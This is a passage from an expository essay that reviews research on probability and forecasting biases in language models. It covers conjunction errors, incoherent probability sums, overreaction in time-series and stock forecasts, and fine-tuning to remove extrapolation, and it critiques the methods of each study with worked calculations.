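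The original wording rules out an explanation that the researchers do not discuss in this connection, namely that the models misread the word "and". GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 chose "an artist who likes to read" every time, although it does not contain that word. They may still have taken "an artist" to mean an artist who does not like to read, since the other option mentions reading.

### A famous question and new ones

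These results date from 2024, and the models are now several generations old. Later in their study, Chadimová and her co-authors put the original café question to two models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini answered correctly 6 times out of 10, and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking did so 10 times out of 10.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026) found even better results without such models. The study put 16 classic psychology questions, ten about beliefs and six about preferences, to 12 language models, 100 times each. On the belief questions, the large, advanced models often gave mostly rational answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on eight each, and Llama 3 70B on five. All four answered the conjunction question correctly every time.

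Two of these four language models also did badly on new problems in Jiang and colleagues' tests. With no examples or hints, Llama 3 70B failed at least 80 per cent of the 400 problems with relevant details, and Claude 3 Opus failed at least 60 per cent. Perfect answers to a question from 1983 and frequent errors on new questions would be expected if the models had memorised the old question. The comparison isn't controlled, because the prompts differed. Bini and colleagues also asked for a confidence level, a short explanation and a statement of whether the reasoning was intuitive or analytical, which may have encouraged more careful answers. Their question also joined its parts differently from Jiang and colleagues' stories, most of which used "because", "to" or "so that". Giving the same language model both sets of questions under one prompt would show how much these differences matter.

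Another result from Bini and colleagues suggests that the answers depend on the particular question. Three of the ten belief questions test whether a judge neglects sample size, an error that Tversky and Kahneman also attributed to representativeness. GPT-4 answered two correctly and the third incorrectly every time. Llama 3 70B also failed one of the three every time, but a different one. A general habit of judging by resemblance should have affected all three. The 100 repetitions measure how consistently a language model answers one question, but not how it would answer similar ones.

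### Sums that should come to zero

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, avoided famous questions by testing whether several judgments were coherent, meaning that together they obey the rules of probability, rather than whether each was correct. Someone can be wrong about the chance of rain and still be coherent. Because no single answer is the right one, a language model has no well-known solution to recite.

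They wrote 24 pairs of events, 12 about the weather in England in 2025 and 12 about political and social changes. Examples are "rainy" with "cold" and "Britain left the EU" with "Greece left the EU". In separate prompts, they asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 for the probability of each event and of various combinations, such as A and B, A or B, and B but not A. They then combined the answers into eight sums that must equal zero if the judgments are coherent. Two of them are:

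P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0

Earlier research found that in people, sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms, like the upper one here, average close to zero. Sums with one extra plus term, like the lower one, average above zero, and sums with two extra plus terms deviate about twice as much. Zhu and Griffiths found the same pattern in all four language models, with smaller deviations in the larger models.

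An illustration shows how this can happen. Suppose that a day has a 50 per cent chance of being rainy, a 40 per cent chance of being cold and a 20 per cent chance of being both. The chance of "rainy or cold" is then 70 per cent, and the chance of "cold but not rainy" is 20 per cent. Now suppose that the judge pulls every probability p towards the middle and reports 0.8p + 0.1. The upper sum is still zero:

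0.50 + 0.42 − 0.26 − 0.66 = 0

The lower one is not:

0.50 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.10

The true probabilities cancel, leaving 0.1 for each extra plus term, so sums with two extra plus terms come to 0.2.

This pattern is evidence against some kinds of misreading. If a language model took "and" to mean "or", the upper sum would be 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.5 before any pull towards the middle, although its plus and minus terms balance. But the pattern provides little evidence about representativeness, because the questions didn't describe a person or scene for the events to resemble, and the researchers averaged the results over all 24 pairs.

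### Two accounts with the same average

Zhu and Griffiths considered two formal accounts that psychologists had developed of human judgment. Both accounts assume that a person has coherent underlying probabilities but can't read them directly, and instead draws a small number of samples, for example by recalling past days and counting the rainy ones.

In probability theory plus noise, the judge sometimes misreads a sample. Let p be the underlying probability of rain and d the chance of misreading a day. A day counts as rainy if it was rainy and the judge read it correctly, or if it was dry and the judge misread it. The average judgment is therefore

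p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

In the Bayesian Sampler, the judge reads every sample correctly but does not fully trust a small number of them. The judge therefore combines the samples with a prior belief that favours neither outcome. In effect, this adds β imaginary rainy days and β imaginary dry days to the N real samples. If x of the real samples are rainy, the judgment is

(x + β) ÷ (N + 2β)

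On average x equals Np, so the average judgment is

Np ÷ (N + 2β) + β ÷ (N + 2β)

The two averages are identical when d = β ÷ (N + 2β). With N = 8 and β = 1, d is 0.1 and both accounts give 0.8p + 0.1. Both therefore predict deviations of 0.1 for sums with one extra plus term and 0.2 for sums with two. Averaged judgments cannot separate the accounts, however many are collected, because for any d below one half there is a Sampler that predicts the same averages.

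Limited attention gives the same formula, because a judge who puts a weight of 0.8 on the true probability and 0.2 on a default of 0.5 also reports 0.8p + 0.1. A language model that has learned to avoid extreme numbers does the same, whether it learned this from the way people write about probability or from post-training that rewarded cautious answers. The sums show that something pulls the answers towards a default, but not what. They don't determine the default either, because a weight of 0.9 on the truth and 0.1 on a default of 1 would also leave 0.1 for each extra plus term.

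### What could separate them

The accounts differ in how individual judgments scatter around the average. Judgments of an impossible event vary under probability theory plus noise, because the judge misreads some samples, but are identical under the Sampler, because every sample is the same. The table compares the two accounts for eight samples, with d = 0.1 and β = 1.

| Prediction | Probability theory plus noise | Bayesian Sampler |
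|---|---|---|
| Average judgment when p = 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation when p = 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Average judgment when p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation when p = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Lowest possible single judgment | 0 | 0.10 |
| Highest possible single judgment | 1 | 0.90 |

The lowest judgments can test the Sampler. Under the Sampler, the lowest possible judgment is β ÷ (N + 2β), which is also the average deviation of a sum with one extra plus term. If those sums deviate by 0.1, a Sampler with the same N and β for every question can never answer 0.02, so a single such answer would count against that version of the account. Some of Zhu and Griffiths's events suit this test. For example, Britain left the EU in 2020, so a language model that knows this should have an underlying probability close to 1, but under this Sampler its answer still could not exceed 0.9.

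A defender of the Sampler could reply that the language model draws many more samples for some questions than for others. That would permit extreme answers, but it would also shrink the deviations in sums that contain the questions with more samples, which researchers could check.

Conjunctions are harder to use because neither account, in its basic form, explains why a judge would on average rate a conjunction above one of its parts. Both accounts keep the average judgments in the same order as the underlying probabilities. For example, if Linda has a 5 per cent chance of being a bank teller and a 4 per cent chance of being a feminist bank teller, the average judgments are 14 per cent and 13.2 per cent.

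The accounts need an additional assumption to reverse that order. Perhaps the judge misreads samples of a conjunction more often, because there is more to check. With d = 0.2 for conjunctions, the estimate for "feminist bank teller" is 0.224. Or perhaps the judge draws fewer samples for a conjunction, because it is harder to imagine. With N = 3 and β = 1, the estimate is again exactly 0.224.

The two accounts also differ in the scatter they predict. For a conjunction with a probability of 0.5, the Sampler's standard deviation rises from 0.14 to 0.17 when the number of samples drops from eight to three. Under probability theory plus noise, it stays at 0.18 at any rate of misreading, as long as the number of samples stays at eight. Researchers could therefore test whether a language model's answers vary more for conjunctions than for single events when it places both near 50 per cent.

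### Why Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Sampler

To measure scatter, Zhu and Griffiths asked each question five times at a temperature of 1. Answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, as people's answers do. They accept that this doesn't distinguish the two accounts, since both predict this inverted-U pattern.

Almost any account would predict this curve, because answers between 0 and 1 can average close to 0 only if nearly all of them are close to 0, which leaves little room to vary. The ends of the curve are more informative. At an average of 0.1, the Sampler predicts no variation, while probability theory plus noise still predicts some. Five answers per question are too few to measure this well for any one event, since a variance estimated from five normally distributed answers has a standard error of about 70 per cent of its true value. For open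 models such as Llama 2, researchers could avoid the problem by calculating the probability of each possible answer from the logits.

Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Sampler for a theoretical reason. Under certain conditions, de Finetti's theorem lets researchers rewrite a language model's next-word prediction as Bayesian inference about a hidden quantity. Zhu and Griffiths take this quantity to be the underlying probability of the event. On this view, the prompt serves as the evidence, and training on text supplies the prior.

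The theorem behind the argument requires that the order of the observations doesn't matter, which is plainly untrue of words in a sentence. Zhu and Griffiths admit this but suggest that the assumption may be a useful approximation at the level of meaning. They also assume that the probability the language model outputs is the hidden one, and that the most likely value is close to the average. A prompt such as "What is the probability that Greece has left the EU?" contains no samples of Greece leaving or staying, so it is unclear what N would count.

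A more basic difficulty is that Bayesian inference doesn't by itself produce incoherence. Suppose a judge has a single set of beliefs about rain and cold together, and reports the average probability under those beliefs. Because averages add, the judgments for "rainy" and "cold but not rainy" will sum exactly to the judgment for "rainy or cold". The Sampler breaks the rules only because it applies the same prior to each question separately, as if the events were unrelated. The theorem gives no reason to expect this. A language model might well behave this way, since it answers each prompt on its own, but then the separate treatment explains the incoherence, and many accounts other than the Sampler could include it.

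Zhu and Griffiths also suggest that the pattern is inherent in language models that predict one word after another, because all four models tested showed it. But the experiment included no other type of model for comparison. It also can't show whether the pattern comes from pretraining or post-training. Putting the same questions to base models and their post-trained versions would help distinguish the two.

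### How to compare formal accounts

A good fit is weak evidence for an account if a rival fits equally well. Noise can also produce what look like several other biases, including overreaction in forecasts. Researchers therefore need to check by simulation whether their data could distinguish the accounts. In this recovery check, they generate artificial answers from each account, fit both accounts to each set of answers, and count how often the account that generated them fits better. With only average judgments from the two accounts above, the check would identify the right account no more often than chance.

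It can do much better with individual judgments. For an event with an underlying probability of 0.05 and the same settings as before, a judge following probability theory plus noise counts each sample as an occurrence with probability 0.14, so 30 per cent of the time it counts no occurrences in eight samples and answers 0. An analyst could collect five answers and choose probability theory plus noise if any is below 0.1, and the Sampler otherwise. This rule correctly identifies the Sampler every time and probability theory plus noise 83 per cent of the time. With five answers about each of two such events, the second figure rises to 97 per cent. These percentages assume that the language model reports exactly what the account produces. If it rounds its answers or adds a little noise when it reports them, the simulation has to include that too.

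Researchers can also test the accounts on data they didn't use for fitting. For example, they could fit both accounts to 16 of the 24 pairs of events and predict the answers for the other 8. An account with many adjustable parameters may fit the first 16 pairs well by matching chance patterns that won't recur in the other 8. The predictions have to cover the whole spread of answers, because two accounts with the same averages will predict new averages equally well.

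Many studies fit only one account. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had five language models and 120 people play the Iowa Gambling Task, where players repeatedly choose from four decks without knowing what each deck pays. Two decks offer high rewards but larger losses, and the other two offer lower rewards but pay more in the long run. The models did better than the people.

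The researchers then fitted an account in which the player keeps a running value for each deck. After every round, the player multiplies all the old values by a number A and adds the latest result to the value of the chosen deck. Other parameters set how strongly the player responds to the size of a result, how much more losses count than gains, and how consistently the player chooses the deck with the highest value. The average A was about 0.71 for people and between 0.86 and 0.99 for the language models. Li and colleagues conclude that the language models rely more on accumulated past results than people do, and that the two have different cognitive processes.

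The language models certainly behaved differently, but the values of A describe a process only if the language models keep running values that fade over time. Their prompt listed every earlier choice and its result, so the task did not require memory. A language model that simply added up each deck's record from that list would also appear to have an A close to 1. To test the account, the researchers would have to fit that simpler rule too and compare how well each predicts new choices. They checked that their fitting procedure had settled on stable values, but an incorrect account can pass that check.

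In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied what language models would say to someone whose cake, for instance, deserved one star out of five. They used a formal account of politeness that psychologists had developed for people, which gives separate weights to being informative, being kind and appearing to care about both. On held-out answers, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for weights chosen at random. The fitted weights therefore contain information about the answers, but random weights are too weak a baseline to show that this account is better than another account of politeness.

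They also changed the instructions. Prompts that told the language models to be informative, or to make the listener feel good, shifted the weights in the expected directions. A similar experiment could separate the two accounts of probability judgment. Researchers could tell a language model that only one in ten of the statements on their list is true. This might change its underlying probabilities, but those cancel in the sums. A Sampler that adopted the one-in-ten figure as its prior for every question would pull its answers towards 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the deviation for each extra plus term would fall from 0.1 to 0.02. If misread samples cause the deviation, it should stay at 0.1.

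## Forecasts that follow the latest numbers too closely

Noise causes a similar problem in research on forecasts. Economists often test for overreaction by checking whether forecasters tend to revise their forecasts too far. Language models do so much as people do, but so would a forecaster who knew the best forecast and reported it with random errors.

Most of the experiments below use a series with an average of 0 and a persistence of ρ:

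next value = ρ × latest value + random shock

The rational forecast is ρ times the latest value for one period ahead and ρ² times the latest value for two periods ahead. At ρ = 0, it is always 0. At ρ = 1, the series is a random walk, so the effect of a shock never fades and the best forecast is the latest value.

Someone who forecasts both one and two periods ahead in every round forecasts each value twice. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and Monday's value is 8. The rational forecast for Wednesday is then 2. If Tuesday's value turns out to be 20, the forecast for Wednesday rises to 10, a revision of +8. If Wednesday's value is 6, the forecast error (outcome minus forecast) is −4. The error-on-revision regression, which Duffy and his co-authors used with the Osaka students, fits a line through many such pairs:

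forecast error = a + b × forecast revision

A rational forecaster has b = 0, because the revision does not help predict the error. A negative b again means overreaction, and a positive b means underreaction. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, credit the approach to a 2015 article by Coibion and Gorodnichenko.

### How people forecast

In *Overreaction in Expectations*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 207 people to series with persistence ρ of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 and shocks with a standard deviation of 20. Each person saw 40 past values on a graph, then forecast the next two values in each of 40 rounds and earned more for accurate forecasts. b was negative, and more negative for series with low persistence.

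The researchers did not rely on b, however, because when ρ is low, a nearly rational forecaster hardly revises, so estimates of b become erratic. The researchers also warn that noise in the newer forecast can by itself make b negative. If someone types a number that is 5 too high, the revision goes up by 5 and the error goes down by 5.

They preferred to regress the forecast on the latest value. The slope is the persistence the forecasts imply, and careless errors don't bias it if they are unrelated to the latest value. As the true ρ rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, the implied persistence was 0.45, 0.62, 0.77, 0.85, 0.91 and 0.99, so people adapted to the series they saw, but not enough.

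As in the Osaka experiment, diagnostic expectations can't explain the overreaction at ρ = 0. A forecaster who always assumes the same persistence would have the same slope in every group. Gabaix's version of inattention, which mixes the true persistence with a default, fits the one-period forecasts better but fails at longer horizons. Someone who assumes a persistence of 0.45 should carry less than 0.1% of today's deviation into a forecast ten periods ahead, but people still overreacted at that horizon.

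Afrouzi and his co-authors propose instead that people take the latest value as a first guess at the series' long-run average, and that correcting the guess with older values takes effort. In the version they fitted, a forecast h periods ahead responds to the latest value by

ρ^h + c × (1 − ρ^h)^(1/3)

where c rises with the cost of using older values, and the second part can't exceed 1 − ρ^h. Setting c to 0.45 matches the result at ρ = 0 and gives 0.62 at ρ = 0.2, 0.78 at 0.4 and 0.93 at 0.6. The last figure is somewhat above the observed 0.85.

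This form of limited attention predicts overreaction because people default to the latest value and give older values too little weight. To test this further, the researchers drew a red line at zero on the graph in one condition, and in another they made people click on the value from ten periods earlier before forecasting. Both changes reduced overreaction. This is better evidence than the formula's fit because the researchers changed what people looked at while keeping the series the same.

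### The same experiment with a language model

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave the task to Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. The model received the last 40 values as text and predicted the changes over the next two periods. As with people, b was negative for all six series and closest to zero for the random walk.

The table compares their estimates with what three simple forecasters would produce. Only the second column comes from Gao and colleagues. The rest is calculated here from the experiment's design, as a check.

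| ρ | Qwen3-32B | Rational forecast plus noise | Repeats the latest value | Diagnostic (θ = 0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.500 | −0.500 | No revisions |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.482 | −0.400 | −0.280 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.436 | −0.300 | −0.277 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.375 | −0.200 | −0.273 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.314 | −0.100 | −0.267 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.260 | 0 | −0.260 |

The table has no column for limited attention with the average or an old forecast as its default, because that explanation predicts underreaction, which means a b of zero or above. For a diagnostic forecaster who knows the process, b at any ρ above 0 is −θ(1 + θ) ÷ ((1 + θ)² + θ²ρ²), which barely changes with ρ. Setting θ to 0.39 matches Qwen at ρ = 1, but the predicted overreaction is then much too weak at ρ = 0.2.

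Extrapolation predicts revisions at ρ = 0, because each new value changes the forecast. A forecaster who repeats the latest value has b = −(1 − ρ) ÷ 2. This is close to Qwen's result at ρ = 0. At ρ = 1, where repeating the latest value is the best forecast, the formula gives b = 0, but Qwen's result is −0.26. An extrapolator could match that result by extending the trend, adding a little under half of the latest change to the latest value.

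### Noise that looks like overreaction

The results in the noise column can arise without any mistaken belief. At ρ = 0 the rational forecast is always 0. Suppose a language model reports 0 plus an error unrelated to the data each time, and the errors in the older and newer forecasts are independent with variance s². The revision is the newer error minus the older one, so its variance is 2s². The newer error enters the forecast error with a minus sign, so the covariance between the revision and the forecast error is −s². The coefficient is therefore −s² ÷ 2s² = −0.5, however small the noise is.

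At higher persistence, the forecaster also makes justified revisions, which dilute the effect. With shocks of variance σ², the result is

b = −s² ÷ (ρ²σ² + 2s²)

The shocks have a standard deviation of 20, and noise with a standard deviation of 14.7 gives −0.26 at ρ = 1. The same amount of noise comes within about 0.07 of Qwen's result for every other series, a better fit than either of the other columns. So noise can produce the pattern that Gao and colleagues describe as the central finding about people. In any case, resemblance to people is weak evidence of a shared process. In nine experiments on business decisions, including one on forecasting, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*) found that language models often reproduced the direction of human effects but frequently missed the spread of people's answers.

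At ρ = 0, b cannot distinguish noise from extrapolation, even in principle. The next value is unrelated to all earlier values, so b depends only on the spread of the two forecasts and the correlation between them, regardless of what caused the spread. Qwen's newer forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9 and its older ones 21.2. If the two were uncorrelated, b would be −0.44, close to the measured −0.456.

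Gao and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which rules out nearly all sampling randomness. The forecasts can still be noisy, because each prompt contained different numbers and a language model can respond to irrelevant details of those numbers. Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 wouldn't reveal this noise, since the model would respond to those details in the same way and return the same answer.

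Repeated sampling is more useful at a temperature above zero. In *Bridging Expectation Signals*, Wang and Liu (2026) told three language models about changes in income or company performance and in the national economy, then asked for a new growth forecast 30 times per condition at a temperature of 0.7. In the most variable condition, GPT-4o's answers had a standard deviation of 1.96 around a mean of −5.08, after a starting forecast of 3. In another, DeepSeek-V3 gave the same answer all 30 times. Sampling noise evidently differs widely between language models and tasks, so researchers can't assume that results from one apply to another.

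The spread of Qwen's forecasts is more useful for telling the explanations apart. This table gives the standard deviation of the one-period forecasts, again with calculated values for the simple forecasters. It leaves out the random walk, which has no fixed spread.

| ρ | Rational | Rational plus noise | Repeats the latest value | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.7 | 20.0 | 18.9 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 15.3 | 20.4 | 21.1 |
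| 0.4 | 8.7 | 17.1 | 21.8 | 21.3 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 30.5 | 33.3 | 34.5 |

Now repeating the latest value fits best, and noise alone produces too little scatter. Neither forecaster fits both tables, so a mixture is more plausible. If noise with a standard deviation of 14.7 is present throughout, the remaining spread would imply a persistence of about 0.6 at ρ = 0 and 0.9 at ρ = 0.8, not far from the 0.45 and 0.91 found in people. Other mixtures would also fit the figures.

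The wording of the task may have contributed. Gao and colleagues asked for changes because they wanted Qwen to start from the latest value, as people seem to when they look at a graph. Each forecast is therefore the latest value plus Qwen's answer, so to forecast 0 after a value of 17, it has to answer −17. A language model that answers "no change" whenever it can't predict the next value will look like a strong extrapolator. Asking for the next value directly would show how much of the result depends on the format.

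Regressing the forecasts on past values would measure extrapolation without the bias from noise, but Gao and colleagues don't report that regression for these series. Researchers could also ask for the newer forecast twice, in different words, and compute the error from one answer and the revision from the other. Noise that differs between the two answers would no longer push b below zero.

The two prompt experiments have the same problem. Telling Qwen that it was a sophisticated rational investor left b almost unchanged. A paragraph that defined extrapolation bias and warned against it moved b from −0.260 to −0.150 at ρ = 1, but only from −0.456 to −0.438 at ρ = 0, where extrapolation is most clearly a mistake. However, b at ρ = 0 doesn't measure the size of the error. If the warning halved every forecast in that group, b would stay the same, so the warning may have reduced the errors much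 more than the change in b reflects.

### Uncertainty about the persistence

Qwen had to infer ρ from 40 numbers. Some overreaction might therefore be a reasonable response to uncertainty about ρ, especially if most series in its training data are persistent.

Forty values are fairly informative, though. At ρ = 0, ordinary statistical estimates of the persistence and the average have standard errors of about 0.16 and 3.2. Forecasts based on these estimates would have a standard deviation of roughly 4.5, whereas Qwen's was 18.9. Under this uncertainty, diagnostic expectations could also exaggerate the forecasts, since the estimated persistence is rarely exactly zero. But θ would have to be about 5 to produce as much spread as Qwen's, and Afrouzi and colleagues estimated 0.34 for people in their experiment.

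A strong prior belief in persistence could explain more. Suppose a Bayesian forecaster expects a persistence of 1, then sees 40 values from a series with none. The forecaster will end up with an estimate of 0.45 only if the prior has a standard deviation of about 0.17, which puts a persistence of 0 almost six standard deviations from the prior mean. Such a belief should also weaken as evidence comes in, but Afrouzi and colleagues found that the gap between people's forecasts and statistical ones changed little over the rounds. Telling MIT students the general form of the rule, without the value of ρ, made no visible difference. The Osaka students overreacted even though they knew ρ exactly.

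This is good evidence that uncertainty is not the main cause in people. The question is still open for language models, but it would be easy to settle by stating ρ in the prompt. A model that overreacts only because it is unsure of ρ should stop when the prompt states that ρ = 0, while one that follows the latest number out of habit should continue.

### Forecasts of stock returns

Real stock returns provide a cleaner test, because Gao and colleagues did regress forecasts on past values. They gave Qwen the last twelve monthly returns of S&P 500 companies, without names or dates, and asked for the next return. For each extra percentage point in the latest month's return, the forecast rose by 0.39 points, while the actual next return fell by about 0.05 points. Past returns accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in the forecasts after adjustment for company and month, so noise can't be the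 main explanation.

The direction of Qwen's forecasts also counts against simple diagnostic expectations. A diagnostic forecaster exaggerates the rational revision but keeps its direction, so one who knew that returns tend to reverse slightly would forecast too large a reversal, whereas Qwen forecast a continuation. The account could fit this result only if Qwen wrongly believed that returns persist, and that belief would then explain most of the error.

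Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found the same tendency in GPT-4o. They used 1,283 contests from a website where people ranked ten stocks by expected performance over the following week, and gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of anonymous returns for each stock. GPT-4o's rankings weighted the latest week more than ten times as heavily as the week before, compared with about three times for the human rankings. Actual returns again tended to reverse.

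Memorised prices are an unlikely cause. The weight on the latest week was 25.6 in simulated contests from after GPT-4o's training data ended, compared with 23.3 in contests from before. The pattern also persisted when the researchers described the same numbers as quarterly changes in cash flow. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o was repeating advice about share prices, but both labels are financial, so temperatures or rainfall would have been a better comparison.

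GPT-4o may also have sorted the stocks by the last column of the table, a shortcut that requires no belief about persistence. When the researchers used ranks in place of returns, past ranks explained 84 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o's rankings, and only the latest two weeks had a significant effect. But sorting can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o also gave the most weight to the latest month when it saw only one series, the returns of the S&P 500, and judged whether the market would rise or fall over six months.

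The researchers used this market task to test whether GPT-4o adapts to persistence. They simulated series of twelve monthly returns with autocorrelations from −0.9 to 0.9. (Autocorrelation is persistence that can also be negative, when high values tend to precede low ones.) If the latest return is 1 point above average, the next six should add up to about 4.2 points above average at an autocorrelation of 0.9, and about 0.2 points below at −0.9. The weight that GPT-4o gave to the latest return changed little, from 6.6 at 0.9 to 6.4 at 0 and 5.9 at −0.9.

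Chen and colleagues say that GPT-4o, like people, overreacts more when a series is less persistent. It does, but only because the right response changes with persistence while GPT-4o's stays nearly the same. People's implied persistence, by contrast, more than doubled between ρ = 0 and ρ = 1. GPT-4o's behaviour is closer to a fixed rule. Uncertainty about persistence explains it poorly, since even twelve values are usually enough to distinguish a persistence of 0.9 from one of −0.9.

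Prompts only partly corrected the models' overreliance on recent numbers. On the market task, asking GPT-4o to apply a suitable statistical method reduced the weight on the latest month from 9.17 to 7.61. The best prompt, which summarised research on how investors extrapolate, reduced it to 6.21, a cut of roughly 30 per cent. Gao and colleagues' warning worked somewhat better on Qwen's stock forecasts, reducing the weight from 0.39 to 0.23. These partial failures are mild evidence against the explanation that the models misread the task, and weaker evidence about where the error comes from.

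### Intervals that miss on one side

Chen and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o was too sure of its forecasts. They gave it up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked for an expected return, a low value that the actual return had a 10 per cent chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. The range between the low and high values should contain 80 per cent of outcomes. Across 485 usable answers, it contained 69 per cent, with 19 per cent above it and 11 per cent below. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of each stock's past returns would have contained 78 per cent.

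GPT-4o's lower bound was nearly right, but its upper bound was too low. If its intervals had been too narrow on both sides, about 15 per cent of outcomes should have fallen above them and about 15 per cent below. The result is more surprising because GPT-4o was optimistic. Its forecasts averaged 2.0 per cent a month, while the past returns in the prompts averaged 1.4 per cent, and shifting the whole interval upwards would produce more misses below it.

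The researchers attribute this to neglect of skewness, since individual stocks occasionally make very large gains. That explanation needs to be more exact, because ignoring skewness doesn't by itself make intervals too narrow. For example, an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1 is extremely skewed and never negative. A forecaster who knows the mean and standard deviation but assumes a symmetric bell curve gives an 80 per cent interval of −0.28 to 2.28. About 10 per cent of outcomes lie above it and none below. A forecaster who correctly puts the low end at 0.11, but sets the high end equally far above the mean at 1.89, leaves 10 per cent below and 15 per cent above. GPT-4o's misses look more like this second case, in which the forecaster underestimates how high the good outcomes can go.

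Reversing the sign of every return in the prompt would test this explanation. The excess misses should move to the low side if GPT-4o neglects whichever tail is longer, but not if it avoids naming large gains. Simulated returns with no skewness would show whether any general overconfidence remains.

Narrow intervals would not show that overconfidence caused the extrapolation. GPT-4o had no private signal whose precision it could overestimate, and the smooth diagnostic expectations of Bianchi and colleagues can produce both narrow intervals and extrapolation without any overestimated signal precision.

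### Forecasts by association

A different explanation is associative memory, in which a cue brings similar experiences to mind and these influence the judgment even when they are irrelevant. A run of gains might activate what a language model learned from text about booming markets, and its forecast would rise without the model estimating how persistent the gains are.

*Memory and Generative AI* (Zheng, 2025) tested whether irrelevant cues affect investment choices. Several GPT models chose repeatedly between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. A good stock gained $10 three times in four, and a bad stock gained $10 one time in four. Before each choice, the model saw a picture, such as a marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and recalled something associated with it. The instructions said the picture had nothing to do with the investment. The models were 17.7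 per cent more likely to choose the stock after the most positive pictures than after the most negative ones.

But the pictures had no substantial effect on their estimates of the probability that the stock was good. The language models gave their estimates after seeing the stock's latest payoff, which may have weakened any effect. The result is still a problem for explaining forecasts by association, because a forecast is a belief and the pictures changed only the choices. Zheng concludes that memory affects the willingness to take risks.

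Zheng then trained versions of GPT-4o mini on invented news stories or restaurant reviews. The version trained on positive financial news chose the stock 65 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the version trained on negative news. For the versions trained on positive and negative restaurant reviews, the figures were 49 and 36 per cent. The news sets were unequal, with 9,987 positive stories and 2,713 negative ones, but the two sets of reviews were almost the same size.

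Training on reviews about dinner can change a language model's financial choices, but this doesn't show that the model recalled any particular experience. Cheerful text may simply make a cheerful continuation more likely, which is how Zheng describes the mechanism in statistical terms, and that is hard to distinguish from copying a tone. If specific memories were responsible, a picture of a rising market should have more effect than an equally happy picture of a wedding. When Zheng used a language model built for reasoning, or asked for step-by-step reasoning, the choices became almost rational.

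### What fine-tuning corrects

Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen to remove the extrapolation. They used low-rank adaptation, which keeps a network's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The training data contained about 30,000 forecasting problems with the rational forecast as the answer. After this training, b ranged from −0.073 to −0.003 on new series and was not statistically significant for any value of ρ.

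The forecasts did improve, but b is again a poor measure of the improvement. At ρ = 0, the standard deviation of the one-period forecasts fell from 18.9 to 4.0, about what a competent statistician would achieve with 40 values. For the series with ρ from 0.2 to 0.8, it was 6.1, 9.5, 14.8 and 25.9, close to the rational figures. The two-period forecasts improved less. At ρ = 0, they still had a standard deviation of 12.1 and an average of 6.0, although the correct forecast is always 0. This remaining error helped bring b close to zero because it added variation to the revisions. If the two-period forecasts had become as accurate as the one-period forecasts, and the errors in the two had been unrelated, b would have returned to −0.5.

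The result rules out a fixed limit in the design of Qwen's network as the cause of the original error, because the network can evidently extract the persistence of a series from 40 numbers and use it.

If training on correct answers improves the forecasts, most of the competing explanations remain possible, because such training rewards whatever brings the forecasts closer to those answers. It would reduce the weight on the latest value if that was too high, but it would also suppress irrelevant variation, replace a mistaken prior about persistence, and teach a language model what the researchers wanted if it had misread the request for changes. Wang and Liu found that fine-tuning made a smaller Qwen model's answers less variable, so reduced noise is a realistic explanation. Training on restaurant reviews can also alter a model's investment choices, so a change in behaviour after training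 need not reverse whatever originally caused the behaviour.

Gao and colleagues suggest that Qwen learned to extrapolate from financial writing during pretraining, and that human raters may have reinforced the habit in post-training. They infer this partly because prompts failed to correct the error, which they take as evidence that it lies in the network's parameters and not in the framing of the task. But a tendency to misread a certain kind of question is also stored in the parameters, so this evidence doesn't rule out misreading. Running the experiment on the base model would show whether the error was there before post-training. Pretraining two small networks, one with financial text and one without, would directly test whether financial writing is the source.

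Gao and colleagues also trained a separate version of Qwen on actual stock returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested its forecasts on returns from 2016 to 2024. Fine-tuning changed the weight on the latest month from 0.39 to −0.12, while the actual relationship in the test period was −0.05. The fine-tuned version forecast reversals more than twice as strong as those that occurred. It may have learned the stronger reversals of an earlier decade, or it may still give the latest month too much weight, but with the opposite sign.

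## Choosing laboratory experiments: loyalty to prior knowledge or overreaction to new data

In the forecasting tasks, language models had little information beyond the numbers in the prompt. A chemist choosing the next experiment also knows the literature. The chemist can err by sticking with a favourite catalyst despite poor results or, conversely, by abandoning a good idea after one disappointing yield.

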